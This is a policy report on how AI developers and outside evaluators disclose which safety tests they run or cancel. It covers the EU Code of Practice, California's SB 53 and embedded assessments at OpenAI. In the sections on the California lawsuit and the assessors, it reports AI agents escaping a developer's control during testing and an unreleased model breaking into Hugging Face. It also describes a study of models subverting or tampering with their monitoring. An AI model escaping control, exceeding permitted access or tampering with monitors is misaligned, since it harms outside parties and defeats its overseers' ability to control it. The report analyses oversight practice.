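Researchers usually model disclosure proposals on medicine. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, and study registration in the social sciences. They say these fields benefited from such standards, but give no figures for how much selective reporting fell. Their comparison therefore explains how registration could work in AI, but is not evidence of how well it would work.

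Registration could also be harder for AI evaluation than for medicine. The drug in a clinical trial stays the same, whereas a developer may still be training its model while evaluators test it. New abilities can appear that nobody planned to test, and a developer shouldn't ignore them just because their tests weren't registered. Dated amendments to the registration would solve most of these problems. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Reuel and colleagues propose linking their reporting tool to separate registration systems.

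A register is also of little use unless someone compares it with the final report. In STREAM's example, the developer sends its conditions to the British and American government institutes, which would be well placed to check. They would need enough staff, and permission to say publicly that a registered test was missing from the report.

### Could disclosure do harm?

Some details of an evaluation could help people misuse a model. For these, McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation by an independent third party, such as a government institute. A developer that uses it loses no marks for withholding those details. ISED similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer.

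This works well for test questions and attack methods, but some gaps are sensitive in themselves. An attacker would learn what to try first from a statement such as "Nobody tested Heron's filters on requests in Welsh", but not from the lack of chemistry tests. A developer could name the untested area in public, tell the third party about the specific weakness, and publish the rest once it has fixed the problem. The value of an attestation also depends on its wording. A statement that the institute has seen the details is much weaker than one that the details support the developer's conclusion.

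Another objection is that developers will optimise for whatever evaluators say they test. ISED warns that developers can use published test questions to generate similar training data, and concludes that evaluators must keep a large proportion of their questions private. It also warns that rigid reporting rules would encourage gaming. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve this, because developers can also optimise for a published list of topics. If an outside evaluator announces tests for help with viruses but not with toxins, a hurried developer might train its model to refuse only the questions about viruses.

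The objection doesn't apply to a developer's own tests, because the developer knows the plan whether or not it publishes it. Outside evaluators can register their plan privately and publish it after testing. They would also have to vary some of their topics between models, or developers would learn the pattern.

A more practical worry is that disclosure takes work. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists are demanding to fill in, duplicate work across teams and haven't been widely adopted. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators already lack, especially in small organisations. McCaslin and colleagues, however, say that many of their items need only a few sentences, and they provide a template. A statement of priorities should be among the easiest parts of a report to write, because evaluators already know which tests they cancelled.

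However, statements that take little effort to write can turn into boilerplate. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they rejected a question about whether the report describes how the test was developed, and preferred to ask about the question-writers' experience in the subject. The same approach would suit disclosures about priorities. A company could put "Time constraints limited the scope of testing" in every report, whereas SecureBio's statement about the day it lost with Astra fits only one. Dates, staff numbers and the names of cancelled tests are hard to reuse, and an outside evaluator who was there can contradict them, but the reasons given for a decision are easier to fake. Staufer and colleagues accept that verification is difficult, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

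The hardest objection to answer is that candid developers look worse than silent ones. Heron's specimen would make an unflattering news story, while a rival that had also skipped chemistry testing but said nothing would give journalists nothing to quote. The researchers' scoring systems do reward candour, since Staufer and colleagues give full marks to a report that says nobody reviewed the work and explains why, and McCaslin and colleagues give half marks for honest but incomplete entries. But few customers or journalists will look up those marks. A shared template would help more, because readers can see an empty box marked "cancelled tests" but are unlikely to notice that a paragraph is missing. It would help only if the rival had to use it too, because companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

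## What do laws and voluntary agreements require to be disclosed?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), explains in detail how they can do this and what they should report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The Code describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but adds that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't meet these duties.

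### A cancelled study under the EU Code

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, has signed the Code. Who would find out that the developer cancelled its biology uplift study in April to save money?

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer's safety framework must describe and justify the trigger points at which it runs lighter tests, such as automated question sets. A trigger could be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a decision to give more users access. If Heron's developer ran its biology questions each time it doubled the training computation, it would have to explain why that was often enough. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

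The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. This estimate could help the AI Office work out which tests the company should be preparing. For example, if the company expected to reach a higher biology tier by the summer, cancelling its main biology study in April would seem inconsistent with that estimate.

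Before launch, the developer must fully assess each systemic risk. The Code lists uplift studies as an example of a suitable method but doesn't require them. The methods used must suit the model and the risk, be at least state of the art, and include some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Heron's developer could argue that its question set was enough, since under the Code scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk. The developer would have more trouble arguing that it lacked the resources for an uplift study, because the Code requires adequate staff, computation and engineering support for evaluators.

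The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report. This must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The duty to report all relevant results is a good defence against selective reporting, because a developer that ran three uplift studies couldn't send only the one that found no uplift. However, the duty doesn't cover studies that were never started.

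The AI Office might still notice that something was missing, because the Model Report must describe the resources evaluators had. Heron's developer would have to report that five people had three weeks, or about 15 business days. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, so the AI Office could ask what the company had cut.

The AI Office could also ask for the company's records. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply them on request. Cancelling the main study of the gravest risk ought to count as a key decision, but the Code doesn't define the term. The company also doesn't have to compile these records until the AI Office asks for them. It must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least 10 years after launch, which would help investigators after an accident, though the description might not mention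 the cancelled study.

Heron's missing chemistry tests would be easier to spot, because the Model Report must describe the company's modelling of each risk, and an official who read it would see that nobody had modelled a chemical attack. The test results alone might not show this. The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one risk and asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so a company could write only biological ones and still have results for that risk. The Code also says that evaluation teams should include people with relevant domain knowledge, and Heron's developer had lost its only chemist.

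A company should give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the test documentation. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office can check the evidence behind the company's reasons.

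### What the regulator sees and the public does not

The Code requires much less disclosure to the public.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points for lighter tests | Described and justified in the framework | Possibly in a summary of the framework |
| Test results | All relevant results, with random samples | High-level description |
| Test methods and elicitation | In the Model Report | No specific duty |
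| Evaluators' time, staff and computation | In the Model Report | No specific duty |
| Reasons for using no external evaluator | In the Model Report | No specific duty |
| Key decisions in the risk assessment | On request | No specific duty |
| Tests considered but not run | No specific duty, though the records of key decisions may include them | No specific duty |

Companies only have to publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could probably meet this standard by publishing its biology score and a paragraph on its safeguards, without saying how long the tests took.

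It makes sense to tell a regulator more than the public, because the regulator can read attack scenarios and trade secrets without passing them on. But this only works if the regulator has people who know what to ask for. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had too few such people, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also worried that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. Officials in that position are unlikely to request a company's records just to check whether it cancelled a study.

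### Less testing for models that seem no riskier

The Code relaxes several duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions when compared with a safe reference model. First, the company must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, although the company can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

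Anthropic similarly assesses some models by comparing them with more capable ones. The Code addresses one weakness of that approach by requiring a separate comparison for each risk. A model that was weaker overall but better at virology would not qualify for the biological risk, if the benchmarks detected the difference. However, these benchmarks are cheap tests, and it is still unknown how well they predict the results of expensive ones.

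For an exempt model, the company doesn't have to bring in external evaluators before release, offer them free access afterwards or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must justify the exemption to the regulator, the AI Office, but the Code doesn't require it to tell the public anything.

Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference model if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the assessment that the Code now requires. The Code also does not make clear whether an exempt model can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

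If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work that it skipped.

### Outside testers under the EU Code

For models that aren't exempt, signatories must use qualified external evaluators before release. They can release a model without them only if they searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the Model Report, signatories must explain why they chose their external evaluators or justify having none, so Heron's developer couldn't simply say it had run out of time.

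A later provision could do more to fill gaps in testing. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. A laboratory with a chemist could then run the tests that Heron's developer left out, without persuading the company that they were worth running.

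The company can't retaliate against these evaluators if they follow the Code's rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company selects the evaluators by criteria it writes and publishes, and the Code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate. People would already be using the model by the time anyone found a problem.

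### State laws in the United States

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first law in the country to regulate frontier AI developers. As enacted, the law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risk, set capability thresholds and use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in a system card.

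SB 53 gives the public a firmer right to information than the EU Code does, because under SB 53 a large developer can't decide that publication is unnecessary. But it only guarantees summaries. The law does not specifically require a developer to publish its elicitation methods, how much time its evaluators had, which tests it rejected, or why it chose some tests over others. Heron's developer could summarise its biology and cyber results and leave out the cancelled study.

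This would be riskier if the company's published framework had promised an uplift study, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The law therefore makes a detailed promise about testing more binding than it would be under a voluntary policy, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

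OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as the framework California requires and as the public summary of its EU framework. Californian law can therefore affect what Europeans can read, because a company that must publish a document in one place gains little by withholding it elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said at the signing that the act would require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither requirement by itself would make developers disclose that they had cancelled a test.

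States can also sue a company over what it says about its testing. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the second, Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. For example, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen.

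The lawsuit has already made some information public. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint cites more than 80 cases in which agents escaped OpenAI's control during its tests. OpenAI had told the state about these cases, and not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the full extent of the problem is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

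If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about how they describe their testing. But proving that "constant oversight" was false is easier than proving that silence about a cancelled study was misleading. So a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say less about its tests, unless another law requires disclosure.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, six technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls.

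Such an assessment might not reveal much about testing priorities. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its own policy without asking whether the policy left out an important one. Readers would also need to see the auditor's findings, and a company may commit to being assessed without committing to publish the assessment.

Companies have loosely interpreted their commitment to the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published its safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Some people argued that Google hadn't broken its promise, because the commitment set no precise deadline and didn't require the report to come out with the model.

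### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

OpenAI presented its embedded assessments of November 2026 as support for its commitments under the accord. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The report cited two unnamed people, one of whom said the companies were also considering having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports,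 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Apollo and Transluce have since described their terms with OpenAI in some detail. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog (thezvi), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

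| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert safety controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Time | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Agreed claims, models and periods | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Who decides on people | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part |
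| Redactions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can say about the limits | Which questions it couldn't assess, how redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI refused to confirm something | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

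The last row is the most useful to readers. Suppose Apollo wanted to know whether a model had tampered with its monitoring in October, but OpenAI provided records only for November. Apollo could say that it had been unable to assess October. Otherwise, readers might think Apollo had checked both months and found no tampering.

These rights improve on some earlier terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it removed some interesting supporting details without a note. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

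Apollo has the right to list questions left unanswered by its own investigation, but that right doesn't oblige OpenAI to list the tests it decided against. Transluce may come closer to identifying those tests, because it will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and a gap in coverage is a test that OpenAI didn't run. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results inform decisions to release models. Readers could learn a lot from this work about OpenAI's priorities on alignment, but nothing about how it divides its effort between biology and cybersecurity.

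OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete report, but the published version will leave out at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a significant restriction because some of the most serious known failures happened in unreleased models, including the one that broke into Hugging Face.

METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, but it cannot choose to study a different run instead. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed.

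### Does the access match the pledge?

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

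Von Arx says this matters because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An outsider who doesn't know that a company cancelled a study won't request documents about it. They are much more likely to hear about it from an employee at lunch or find it in an old message thread. Restricting informal contact therefore makes it especially hard to discover which tests a company decided not to run.

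Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Both men had seen the company's dealings with evaluators from the inside, and Transluce's description supports their main point, though they may have a grievance about losing their jobs.

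OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request company statements about things they learn informally, but both depend on OpenAI's agreement.

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a general standard for outside assessments, AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions that evaluators need, including time with the model. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If the other assessors did the same, readers could compare the four arrangements item by item instead of trying to work out what each organisation means by "deep access".

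Mowshowitz thinks the four projects are worthwhile but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor who checked this would have to compare the tests OpenAI promised with the tests it ran, and would probably reveal more about abandoned tests than any of the current projects do.

### Why evaluators depend on developers

Even an evaluator with full editorial control needs the developer's cooperation. Transluce, for example, accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but not to any outside body. It also hopes to be invited back in 2027, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

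Goodfire is harder to distinguish from a contractor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This suggests that Goodfire's staff value their independence, but its assessment still seems designed more to help OpenAI train models than to inform outsiders.

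The EU Code is stricter. It requires independent external evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and to be free from its control in reaching their conclusions. Transluce seems to meet the financial condition. The operational condition is open to interpretation, because it is unclear whether borrowed equipment and a revocable right to be in the building count as dependence. An evaluator that reaches its conclusions freely could still be unable to publish the evidence for them.

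Developers can also restrict an investigation by limiting its length. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and six in total. The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. They disclosed this in their report, so readers could allow for it.

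Evaluators with access to everything would still have to choose what to look at first, and readers would need to know what they didn't get to. METR's team at Anthropic has employee-level access, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests. Krell's company sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his point about workload is a good one.
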